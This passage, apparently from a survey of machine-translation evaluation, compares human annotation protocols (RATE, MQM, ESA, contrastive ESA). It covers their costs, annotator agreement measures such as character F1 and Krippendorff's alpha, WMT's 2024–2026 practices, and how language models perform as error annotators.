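The first two columns are the most informative to compare, because the protocol hardly changed between them. The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators and more than seven times as many major ones. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method. However, the in-house group also had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian, and could highlight omitted words in the source.

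The second and third columns differ in both annotators and protocol. The professionals took more than twice as long and marked 1.3 more errors per segment, but almost none of the additional errors were major. These figures suggest that careful non-specialists can catch most of the serious mistranslations that professionals would.

A similar gap had already appeared under MQM. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience to re-annotate part of WMT's 2023 English–German output. These professionals marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's own MQM annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to differences between the two groups, so a professional background does not guarantee thorough marking. Yet the two groups agreed on which system was better in 95% of system pairs. Annotators can evidently miss most errors and still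 rank systems well, as long as they miss them at similar rates for every system.

### Human and machine translation in the RATE data

In 2021, professionals found human translations better than machine output on both accuracy and fluency. The RATE scores for 2024 output are more mixed. These are the top five on each scale:

| Accuracy | Score | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | Human reference | 87.1 |
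| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | Dubformer | 84.1 |
| Human reference | 80.8 | Yandex | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | Unbabel Tower | 81.1 |
| Unbabel Tower | 76.1 | Claude 3.5 | 78.8 |

Two machine systems beat the human reference on accuracy, but none beat it on fluency. On the RATE score, which adds up accuracy and fluency errors, the human reference, Dubformer and Claude 3.5 were statistically tied. Popov and colleagues argue that WMT's emphasis on meaning hides the difference between the accuracy and fluency results. Under ESA's guidelines, for instance, annotators rate how much of the meaning the translation has preserved.

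The 2021 data showed an early sign of the same pattern. Human translators lost more points than machines for adding content in both language pairs, and for omitting it in Chinese–English. Freitag and colleagues suggested that translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read better. If so, a good human translation will lose accuracy points for choices a client might welcome.

The evidence covers a single human translation of each text, so it doesn't show that machines are more accurate than translators in general. A more careful translator might have come first on both scales. The machine systems are also from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap in fluency.

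### Limits of the RATE evidence

The study covers one language pair with plenty of training data and strong systems. Popov and colleagues see no particular reason why other languages would differ, but they didn't test any. They also acknowledge that a proper comparison of protocols would have the same annotators use every protocol, which they could not afford.

Yandex's system does not seem to have gained much from the professionals' judgments. It came fifth of eight on WMT's overall scores and fifth again on RATE's. On error penalties, it ranked third with the in-house evaluators, fifth with the professionals, and sixth or lower with WMT's annotators. Reporting fluency separately also suits the system, which came third on fluency and sixth on accuracy. None of this shows bias, but an independent group would have been more convincing.

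The 34 seconds for WMT's annotators also needs care, because it matches the figure from Kocmi and colleagues' English–German trial of ESA, which Popov and colleagues cite. WMT's organisers reported 68 seconds per segment for English–Russian in 2025, which may be a better comparison. By that figure, the in-house evaluators took about twice as long as WMT's annotators, not four times.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many of the professionals' extra marks are right. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of those the professionals marked. The professionals may have found many real errors that WMT's annotators missed. But they could also have produced these figures by highlighting a lot of text, which would cover most of what a more sparing group marks.

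### Whether more marks are truer marks

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a partial answer. Three experts independently annotated each of 600 English–Russian translations under RATE. The researchers used the annotations from two of the experts as the standard and measured how well the third agreed with them. They then tested non-specialist "assessors", who had the same RATE training, and WMT's ESA annotators against the same standard.

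Recall here is the percentage of the standard's errors that an annotator also marked. Precision is the percentage of the annotator's marks that match an error in the standard. Two marks match if they overlap by at least one character.

| Annotators | Recall | Precision | Recall, major errors | Precision, major errors | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 46.8 | 44.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
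| Assessors, two translations together | 39.3 | 47.1 | 55.7 | 63.2 | 68.0 |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
| WMT annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 26.6 | 62.8 | 42.7 |

The experts found well over twice as many of the standard's major errors as WMT's annotators did, and their major marks were confirmed slightly more often. For all errors together, the experts had higher recall but lower precision. More than half of one expert's marks had no match in another expert's annotation. Some of these would be real errors that the other expert missed, and others matters of taste.

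The standard favours the experts because its annotations came from people in the same pool with the same training. Even so, their advantage over the assessors is modest. Replacing assessors with experts raised recall by 7.5 points, the same gain as showing assessors two translations of a segment together instead of one at a time.

Those two improvements differ greatly in cost. *Beyond Prompts* puts the cost of annotating 10,000 translated segments once at $48,920 with experts, $6,865 with assessors who see one translation at a time, and $6,500 with assessors who see two together. Showing two translations together therefore saves a little money, while using experts costs more than seven times as much.

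### What extra time contributes

Expertise and time increased together in all these comparisons. The experts in *Beyond Prompts* took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors took five. The extra time may help people find more errors, but it may also result from having more errors to mark. In the first RATE study, WMT's annotators spent about 52 seconds per marked error and the in-house evaluators about 44. These figures are rough, since they divide a median by an average, but they suggest that marking takes up much of the time. The professionals spent about 81 seconds per error, perhaps because under RATE they also had to pick a category and write a comment.

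Annotation time also depends heavily on the text. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found that, under both MQM and ESA, it was more closely related to the length of the translation than to the number of errors marked. RATE's professionals took a median of 3.84 minutes on social media segments and 14.39 minutes on news segments, which were three times as long on average. Setting the same time limit for every segment would therefore rush annotators most on the long ones.

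Riley and colleagues' 2025 re-annotation study comes closest to testing the effect of time alone. They had professional MQM annotators review segments the same annotators had already marked, without telling them whose marks they were. Skill stayed the same, and only the second pass was new. Even these trained professionals had missed a lot the first time. For Chinese–English, they deleted 11% of their original marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number. For English–German, they deleted 10% and added 41%.

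The additions seem to have been mostly real errors, since random ones would have reduced agreement between annotators. When two annotators' work had each been through a second pass, the two sets of annotations agreed more often on which translation of a segment was better. For English–German, agreement rose from 57% to as much as 66%. A different professional did some of the second passes, so extra time alone doesn't explain the rise.

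### Assigning annotators to translations

Even well-trained annotators differ in strictness. In the 2021 Chinese–English data, the most lenient of the six gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest gave 6.27. The averages of the best and worst machine systems differed by only 0.82. If the lenient annotator had judged all of one system's output and the strict one all of another's, the first system would have looked far better even if the two were identical.

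Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to divide the work among annotators so that this doesn't happen. They had three professionals annotate every output from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, which produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing ratings from these under different rules.

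Their measure of success is the probability that a repeat study confirms the first. Suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second study confirms it only if A again scores above B and C again scores above D. This measures whether the rankings are repeatable, not whether they are correct, so a bias shared by all the annotators would not lower the probability.

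The most effective rule was to have the same annotator judge every system's translation of a document. An annotator who is strict or dislikes a particular style then lowers all the scores together. For English–German, the rule roughly doubled the chance of a repeatable ranking compared with random assignment. A weaker rule gave each annotator the same number of outputs from every system but allowed them to come from different documents. It also helped, but generally less. Freitag and colleagues had followed the stronger rule in 2021, but WMT 2020 had not.

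The second finding is that, for a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, evidently because documents varied more than annotators did. The RATE study by Popov and colleagues is consistent with this. When three in-house evaluators instead of one annotated every segment, the scores became steadier but still separated the systems into only six groups. Repeat ratings are more useful when the aim is a reliable score for each segment, as WMT found with DA.

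Dividing the workload equally among annotators worked best for English–German, but for English–Chinese the rankings were more repeatable when a few annotators did most of the work. The English–Chinese annotators disagreed considerably about individual documents but largely agreed once they had seen many, so having each annotator see more documents helped. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement over single documents. This advice is based more on their explanation of the English–Chinese result than on the result itself.

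They also tested the method WMT used to standardise DA scores, which adjusts for each annotator's average and spread. It usually made rankings more repeatable, but the improvement was often small when the same annotator had judged every translation of a document. It helped most when assignment was random or workloads were very uneven. For English–Chinese, it could fully make up for random assignment.

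## Cheaper ways to collect error spans

MQM needs specially trained annotators, who are expensive and, in some languages, scarce. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to ten times as much as a DA score for the same segment. They designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a middle option that collects error marks from translators and bilingual speakers who don't have MQM training.

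### An ESA session

An ESA annotator begins with a tutorial of six short translations and must annotate each one correctly before continuing. The annotation tool then shows a whole document, split into segments, with the source and the translation together.

In the earlier filter sentence, "Switch the device on before you changes the filter .", the annotator highlights "on", which marks it as a minor error, and clicks it again to raise it to major. The annotator also highlights "changes" and the stray space but leaves them as minor. The annotator doesn't choose error categories, and a highlight only has to cover the right word or rough area. If the translation had left something out, the annotator would also mark the "[MISSING]" tag.

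Finally, with the marks still on the screen, the annotator scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Labels at 0, 33, 66 and 100 describe much the same quality levels as the SQM scale, from almost no meaning preserved to perfect meaning and grammar. The filter sentence might get 15. A system's result is the average of its slider scores, so the marks affect the ranking only by influencing the annotator's scores.

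Kocmi and colleagues call that influence priming. A DA annotator has to find, remember and weigh the faults in a paragraph while choosing a score, whereas an ESA annotator has already found the faults and can see them. The ESA annotator can also allow for mistakes a formula would make, such as counting one bad verb as two errors because it has two marks.

The study that tested ESA did not isolate the effect of priming. Doing so would require two similar groups of annotators using the same slider, with only one group marking errors first. The nearest comparison is with WMT's DA scores for the same translations, which WMT had collected from different annotators.

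### The validation study

Kocmi and colleagues used English–German output from WMT 2023, with one human translation and twelve machine translations of 207 source segments. Three separate groups of native German speakers annotated the translations. Eight bilingual annotators used ESA, ten translators from a different supplier repeated the ESA evaluation, and ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. Kocmi and colleagues used WMT's own MQM annotation, which had found many more errors, as the standard for judging all three.

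Thirteen translations make 78 pairs. ESA put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as the MQM standard. The new MQM annotation did equally well, and DA did clearly worse. This is a good result for ESA, since an MQM standard should favour MQM.

The next table shows how well each set of scores matched the standard on single segments. "Computed" scores are calculated from the ESA marks, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

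| Scores | Kendall's tau with WMT's MQM |
|---|---|
| ESA, first group, slider | 0.227 |
| ESA, first group, computed | 0.170 |
| ESA, second group, slider | 0.250 |
| ESA, second group, computed | 0.236 |
| New MQM annotation | 0.189 |
| DA | 0.209 |

In both ESA groups, the slider score did better than the computed one. It also ranked whole systems better. The first group's computed scores did worse than DA, which involved no error marking.

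One likely reason is that annotators notice more errors than they mark. The first group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the second 1.00, and the computed scores fell much further short of the slider scores in the first group. The number of marks was also a poor guide to strictness, since the second group gave slightly higher scores on average (84.5 against 81.8).

The attention checks support the same conclusion. Kocmi and colleagues damaged some translations, as is done in DA, to see whether annotators would notice. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

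| Attention check | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged version scored lower | 86% | 78% |
| Annotator marked the damaged words | 56% | 76% |

ESA annotators usually lowered the score, but they left the damaged words unmarked in 44% of cases. Kocmi and colleagues consider this less important under ESA because annotators can still use the slider to penalize an error they did not mark. That is true for ranking systems, but the missing marks are a bigger problem for training a metric to mark errors, since the metric would learn to treat some glaring errors as correct text.

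### Time and agreement

Across all annotations, the median time per segment was 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM, a saving of 23%. Some annotators work much faster than others, so Kocmi and colleagues also averaged the annotators' individual medians. By that measure, ESA took 34 seconds and MQM 49, which they report as a saving of 32%. Either saving could partly reflect faster annotators in the ESA group, since nobody used both protocols.

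The difference in pay matters more than the difference in time, because the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. An ESA segment also took 34 seconds instead of 49, so it costs about a third as much as an MQM segment.

Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement by having annotators repeat their own work after two months and by comparing different groups. "Errors found again" in the table is how often an annotator marked any error in a segment where the other annotation had one.

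| Measure | ESA, same annotator | MQM, same annotator | ESA, between groups | MQM, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Errors found again | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Major errors found again | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 62.9% |

The paper says ESA was ahead on every measure, but MQM has the higher Kendall's tau when annotators repeat their own work. ESA's figure there is also odd, because it implies that annotators' rankings of segments agreed less with their own earlier rankings than with those of other annotators. The figure may be a misprint or just very noisy.

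ESA's much higher agreement between groups is also hard to interpret. The two ESA groups worked under the same conditions, but the MQM comparison was between the new annotation and WMT's, whose annotators used a different tool, saw the translations in a different order and marked over six times as many errors. Two MQM groups working under matched conditions would probably have agreed better. ESA seems to rank systems about as well as MQM for much less money, but its advantage in consistency is unproven.

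### Letting software mark first

Annotators could save more time by correcting error marks instead of making them. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* tested this on the same 207 segments and thirteen translations. GEMBA, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to find errors, marked the translations first. It is a quality-estimation system, meaning that it judges a translation without a reference. Annotators could then delete its marks, change their severity or add new ones, and they gave the final score themselves.

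| | ESA | Pre-filled ESA | GEMBA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds | n/a |
| Time per error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds | n/a |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | n/a |

(The ESA annotations are those of the first group above, so the 58 seconds must come from a different calculation than the medians.)

Annotators spent only 10% less time on each segment. The time per error fell by more than half, mostly because far more errors were marked, and GEMBA had supplied most of them. Pre-filling therefore offers more detailed annotation for about the same money.

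Skipping segments saves more. When GEMBA found no errors in a translation, annotators added none in 89% of cases, and they gave those translations an average score of 95. Leaving out source segments for which GEMBA found no errors in most systems' translations would cut the budget by up to 24% and change the result of only one comparison between systems.

There is some evidence that annotators didn't simply accept whatever the software showed them, which is the obvious danger of this method. They made as many changes late in the job as early on. They passed about 75% of the attention checks, the same as without help, although GEMBA hadn't marked the damaged words as errors. They also became a little more suspicious after seeing a damaged document, accepting 73% of GEMBA's marks in the document after it, compared with 84% in the document before it.

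These checks mainly rule out annotators becoming more careless over time. An annotator who relied on GEMBA from the first segment would also make a steady number of changes. Annotators agreed more when segments were pre-filled, but people who start from the same marks tend to agree whether or not the marks are right.

The results also suggested bias, since GPT-4 was one of the systems under evaluation and came first in both GEMBA's ranking and the pre-filled ESA ranking. Marking errors with a different language model might reduce this problem. The paper also warns against using pre-filled annotations to test automatic metrics, because they favour the metric that supplied the marks. Training a metric on them carries a similar risk, since the metric would partly learn to imitate GEMBA.

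It is unclear how much people added by correcting GEMBA's marks. On single segments, GEMBA's own scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.416 with WMT's MQM scores, compared with 0.292 for the scores people gave after correcting its marks. GPT-4 may have seen the WMT 2023 data in training, so this result can't establish whether GEMBA's scores were more accurate than people's.

### ESA at WMT in 2024 and 2025

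WMT adopted ESA for its main translation task in 2024, with professional annotators. These annotators marked far fewer errors than the professionals in the RATE study. The protocol was not the only cause, because Popov and colleagues found that their in-house evaluators, who also used ESA, covered 52% of the errors that the RATE professionals marked.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that in 2025 WMT kept ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated, and used MQM for those two. The source texts were now whole documents of several paragraphs. These take longer to read, and under ESA each annotator reread the source for every system.

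### Several translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA (cESA) shows annotators several systems' translations of a document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this. An error in one translation helps the annotator spot errors in the others, seeing a range of possible translations gives the annotator a better sense of what is good, and the annotator reads the source only once.

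Annotators still mark minor and major errors and give each translation its own score from 0 to 100. The scale now moves in steps of 5 and describes how much repair a translation needs. A translation scoring 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one scoring 45 to 60 needs substantial revision, and one scoring 20 or less needs to be started again. Annotators can also go back to earlier screens and change their answers.

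Zouhar and colleagues first tested the new scale and instructions without the side-by-side display. Professional translators judged English–Japanese output from four systems under both ESA and cESA. With cESA, two annotators' scores for a translation differed by 13.4 points on average instead of 15.9, and annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. They also took longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, perhaps because they had used ESA before but not cESA. The ranking was practically as stable with cESA (0.962) as with ESA (0.964), although Zouhar and colleagues say that cESA made it more stable.

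A second, larger trial varied the number of translations on the screen. It covered 97 segments with ten translations each, one of them human, and two sets of annotators each annotated every translation.

| Translations per screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Gap between two annotators' scores | Gap when one annotator repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points |
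| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 1.3 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 1.5 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 1.6 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which gave the shortest time and the closest agreement between annotators. They describe the 31% time saving as a saving over standard ESA, but the 77.8-second baseline is for cESA with one translation per screen, which was slower than standard ESA in the first trial. Together, the two trials suggest a saving of about a quarter over standard ESA, though this estimate is rough because the trials used different annotators and systems.

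Some of the saving coincided with fewer marked errors. Annotators who saw three translations marked 21% fewer errors per segment than those who saw one, and spent 13% less time per error. The lower count seems to conflict with the argument that seeing one translation's errors helps people find another's, though the assessors in *Beyond Prompts* did find more of the experts' errors when they saw two translations together. Perhaps cESA annotators dropped some doubtful marks after seeing that other systems had made the same choice, but the trial had no independent standard for checking whether the missing marks were right.

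### Comparison again

One objection to WMT's old rankings was that a system looked worse when its neighbours on the screen were strong. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores the same system received alongside different neighbours. Stronger neighbours lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, and by 1.4 points in one measurement with three translations on the screen. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to its neighbours made very little difference.

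They call the effect negligible in practice. It is small, but many of the differences between systems are small too. With three translations per screen, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring places in the ranking were under 1.4 points. Choosing at random which systems share a screen guards against this, because over many screens each system appears alongside a similar mix of other systems.

Seeing alternatives may also change which translations people prefer. The human translation came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. With only 97 segments, the change in rank could be chance, but a free but correct translation may also look less strange beside other possible wordings.

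Like WMT's old ranking method, cESA shows annotators several translations on one screen, but it collects scores and error spans where the old method recorded only the order of the outputs. An annotator can give two excellent translations 90 and 85 and two terrible ones 25 and 20, and mark the errors in all four. Simple averages are then enough to rank the systems, without a model like TrueSkill. If the trial's results hold up, comparing translations helps people judge them, and the old method's weakness was that it recorded too little of their judgment. A screen of three translations still yields three pairwise preferences, along with the size of each difference and the errors that may explain it.

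### WMT 2026

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. For the gold-standard scores, it specified that annotators see three outputs per screen, with the rest of the document in view. The same annotations supply the scores and error spans for testing automatic metrics in 21 language pairs. Even with this cheaper protocol, WMT could not obtain human evaluations for English–Korean and dropped the pair from the metric tests.

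The organisers presented the results in Budapest in late October, in the opening session, under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" (Machine Translate, *WMT26*). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation included ten language pairs with no human reference. This is possible because cESA annotators judge each translation against the source.

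"Dynamic" refers to a second way of saving money, by spending less on evaluating systems that are clearly uncompetitive. WMT had previously used automatic metrics to drop weak systems before human evaluation. For 2026 it planned to give nearly every system some human evaluation and to decide during the campaign how much each one received. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors also organise WMT, describes how this can work.

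In their simplest method, annotators first score every system on the same small batch. Each system's chance of getting the next annotation is then proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader would get 48% of the new annotations and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. The ranks change as scores come in, so a good system that scores poorly at first by chance can still move up.

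Systems then have scores for different segments, and one may have had harder segments than another. To correct for this, the method treats each score as a sum:

score = system's quality + segment's difficulty + random noise

It estimates the first two terms from the existing scores, fills in the missing scores, and averages over the same segments for every system. In simulations on WMT data, dynamic allocation ranked the top systems more accurately than an equal split of the same budget.

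Dynamic allocation leaves more uncertainty about the weaker systems. This matters little for finding the best system, but it matters more if the annotations are to train a metric, because they will contain fewer examples of bad translation. Dynamic allocation may also interfere with the safeguard in cESA. A translation scores slightly lower when it is shown beside strong ones, and this penalty may not average out if leading systems increasingly share screens with each other, since their translations would then appear beside stronger ones than the other systems' do.

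### The four protocols compared

The costs below come from studies with different languages and annotators, so they are only a rough guide.

| Protocol | Cost | Annotators needed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Lowest per score, but noisy, so it needs many scores | Crowd workers or bilingual speakers | One score from 0 to 100 |
| MQM | Highest: up to ten times DA per segment | Professionals with MQM training | Place, category and severity of each error; a formula gives the score |
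| ESA | About a third of MQM per segment | Translators or bilingual speakers, after a short tutorial | Place and severity of errors, with many left unmarked; a direct score from 0 to 100 |
| cESA, three per screen | Perhaps a quarter less time than ESA | Professional translators in the trial | As for ESA, with scores that annotators gave while comparing systems |

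## Measuring whether annotators agree

Two people can agree that a translation contains an error but disagree about its location, severity or type, or about what score the translation deserves. The same annotations can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which of these judgments is compared. For the English–German annotations that Freitag and colleagues collected from WMT 2020 output, *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports an agreement of 0.208 on segments and 0.456 on spans, both corrected for chance. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), which describes MQM as notorious for low agreement, reports about 0.51 for sentences in its own data. It warns against comparing that figure with one from an earlier study, which measured agreement on words.

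### Agreement on the place of an error

Suppose two annotators mark the filter sentence, "Switch the device on before you changes the filter .", and both overlook the stray space.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| First mark | "on": major, mistranslation | "on": minor, mistranslation |
| Second mark | "changes": minor, grammar | "you changes": minor, spelling |
| MQM penalty | 6 | 2 |

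Annotators A and B agree that the sentence has two errors and roughly where the errors are. They disagree about the severity of one error, the category of one error and the exact extent of one span, and A's penalty is three times B's.

Character F1, a metric from WMT's 2023 quality-estimation task, measures agreement on both the location and severity of errors. According to *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024), a character earns full credit if both annotations place it in an error span of the same severity, and half credit if the severities differ.

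| Text | Characters A marked | Characters B marked | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| "you" and the space after it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "changes" | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **9** | **13** | **8** |

If A's annotation is the standard, B's precision is 8/13 = 0.62 and B's recall is 8/9 = 0.89. Character F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × credit / (A's characters + B's characters) = 16 / 22 = 0.73

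The result would be the same with B's annotation as the standard.

Long spans affect this measure more than short ones, however serious the errors are. If B had missed "on" completely, F1 would have been 0.70, only slightly lower than before, although "on" reverses the instruction. Including the harmless word "you" lowered F1 much more. Without it, F1 would have been 0.89.

Character F1 has two other weaknesses. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that it gives 0 to every pair of annotations with no overlap, unless both are empty, in which case it gives 1. If A marks nothing and B marks one letter as a minor error, they get the same 0 as two annotators who highlight opposite halves of the sentence. *Mycelium* (2026) notes that the score also depends little on how annotators divide marked text into errors. If one annotator marks a phrase as a single major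 error and another marks its halves as two major errors, their F1 will be close to 1, but their MQM penalties will be 5 and 10.

Span-overlap F1 avoids the length problem by counting errors instead of characters. Any overlap counts as a match, so A and B score a perfect 1. Researchers can also require matching marks to have the same severity or category. If severity must match, A and B score 0 on major errors and 0.67 on minor errors, because B marked two minor errors and A marked one.

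### Agreement on the score

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely annotators' scores agree, compared with chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. Suppose a lenient annotator gives three translations 0, 1 and 5 penalty points and a strict one gives them 3, 4 and 8. They differ by 3 points on every translation, so the observed disagreement is 3² = 9. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all pairs of the six scores, which is 16.6. Alpha is 1 − 9/16.6 = 0.46.

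An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means annotators disagree more than chance would predict. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Alpha also depends on how much the translations vary in quality. Without the worst translation in the example, the annotators still differ by exactly 3 points, but alpha falls to −0.35 because the remaining scores are closer together. A low alpha is therefore more likely when all the translations are good.

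The two annotators rank the translations identically, which alpha does not show. Pairwise ranking agreement does, and Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, define it as follows:

agreement = (pairs ordered the same way + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

The annotators agree on all three pairs, so their score is 1. When ties are rare, guessing would score about 0.5, so a score such as 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing.

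### People compared with language models

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used most of these measures to compare human annotators with four language models. The three researchers work at Apple. Their data came from three sources:

- WMT 2023 output in English–German and Chinese–English, with three MQM annotations of each translation.
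- Web texts of several paragraphs in 70 language pairs, with two MQM annotations of each translation.
- WMT 2025 output in 14 language pairs, with ESA annotations.

The models received adapted versions of the human guidelines but no worked examples. At least 80% of the character positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues located the marks by searching the text for the quoted words.

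The table shows F1 on the WMT 2023 data. The first column compares people with each other, and the others compare each model with the people. All rows except the second use span overlap.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Any error, by characters | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
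| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Annotators agreed only moderately even when any overlap counted as a match. They hardly agreed on several rare categories, with 0.04 for currency formats and 0.00 for register (the level of formality). Their agreement on which segments had no errors was 0.10. The segments were long, and one doubtful minor mark is enough to make two annotators disagree about whether a segment is error-free.

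At least one model matched people on mistranslations and on grammar, and three came close on major errors. The gaps were much wider on punctuation and minor errors, where even the best model had about half the human figure. This weakness matters more as translations improve, because minor errors increasingly decide which system is better. Gemini also matched people on overall MQM scores for Chinese–English, but for English–German, people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. Score agreement was well below 0.667 in every case.

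In the 70-pair data, span-overlap F1 between human annotators was only 0.36. They agreed less on major errors (0.20) than on minor ones (0.27), the reverse of the WMT 2023 result, so people don't always agree more about serious errors. Gemini's alpha for scores was significantly higher than the human figure in 25 language pairs and significantly lower in 7. DeepSeek's was significantly higher in 3 and significantly lower in 55.

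Twenty of Gemini's 25 wins were in language pairs that didn't include English, where people agreed least with each other, so beating them there proves little. Suppose one of two annotators is careful and the other marks at random, and their agreement is therefore about zero. A model that agrees with the careful annotator at 0.4 and the careless one at zero averages 0.2, which is higher than the agreement between the two people, but a second careful annotator might have done better than the model. Something similar may have happened with English–Hindi and English–Thai, where agreement between people was negative or close to zero and Gemini agreed much more with one round of annotation than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models this way to find faulty rounds of human annotation.

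The same caution applies to tests of automatic metrics. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) found that human annotators did not consistently match other people's judgments better than automatic metrics did. When human judgments are noisy, a metric can match them as well as another person does and still make many mistakes.

On the WMT 2025 data, people did better than all four models on every span measure. The models failed most clearly on English–Egyptian Arabic, where about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators gave these translations zero, as the guidelines required, and their alpha was above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave the translations high scores for being otherwise accurate, and their alpha with people was negative. The very high human alpha mostly reflects one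 easy decision with a large effect on the score, whether the translation was in the right dialect, so it is weak evidence of how well annotators agree on ordinary errors.

Almaghout and colleagues doubt that 0.667 is a realistic threshold for such a subjective task. Their results don't show the best that language models can do, since three of the four models ran with reasoning switched off or set low. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 better instructions and two worked examples. Its span F1 against expert annotations was 0.49, slightly above the 0.46 that another expert scored.

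### A second pass

Some disagreement arises because annotators miss errors. In the 2025 re-annotation study, Riley and colleagues had three professionals annotate each document. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. The researchers could then compare two reviewed annotations that had no annotator in common.

Annotations agreed more after review. For Chinese–English, character F1 was 0.31–0.32 between two first-pass annotations, depending on the annotators compared, and 0.36–0.37 between two reviewed ones. For English–German, it rose from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39. Review mainly helped annotators find missed errors, since in every setting they added more marks than they deleted. When they reviewed a colleague's work, they deleted 25% of the marks in Chinese–English and 21% in English–German, and added new marks equal to 59% and 55% of the original number.

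People reviewing existing marks may also accept wrong ones. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. They picked one or two words that none of the three annotators had marked and labelled them as a major error with a random category.

| Reviewer's response to a planted error | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted it | 82.3% | 70.8% |
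| Changed it | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept it | 12.8% | 24.8% |

A few annotators account for much of this. One English–German annotator kept 78.8% of the planted errors, while the median was 13.5%. Each false major error adds 5 points to a segment's penalty, so one uncritical reviewer can inflate penalties considerably.

Software can also make the first marks, as in pre-filled ESA. Compared with people who started from scratch, people who corrected automatic marks agreed better with annotations that two people had worked on. Their character F1 was 0.04 higher for Chinese–English and 0.06 higher for English–German. Against annotations that one person had made and then reviewed, it was no higher for Chinese–English and 0.02 higher for English–German.

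### Two translations side by side

Song and colleagues tested whether seeing two translations together makes annotators more consistent. They used WMT 2023 news output and chose five pairs of systems for each language pair, all close in quality according to an automatic metric. The same three professionals judged each translation with ordinary MQM, with MQM on two translations side by side, and by choosing the better of two without marking errors.

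| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for which translation is better, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
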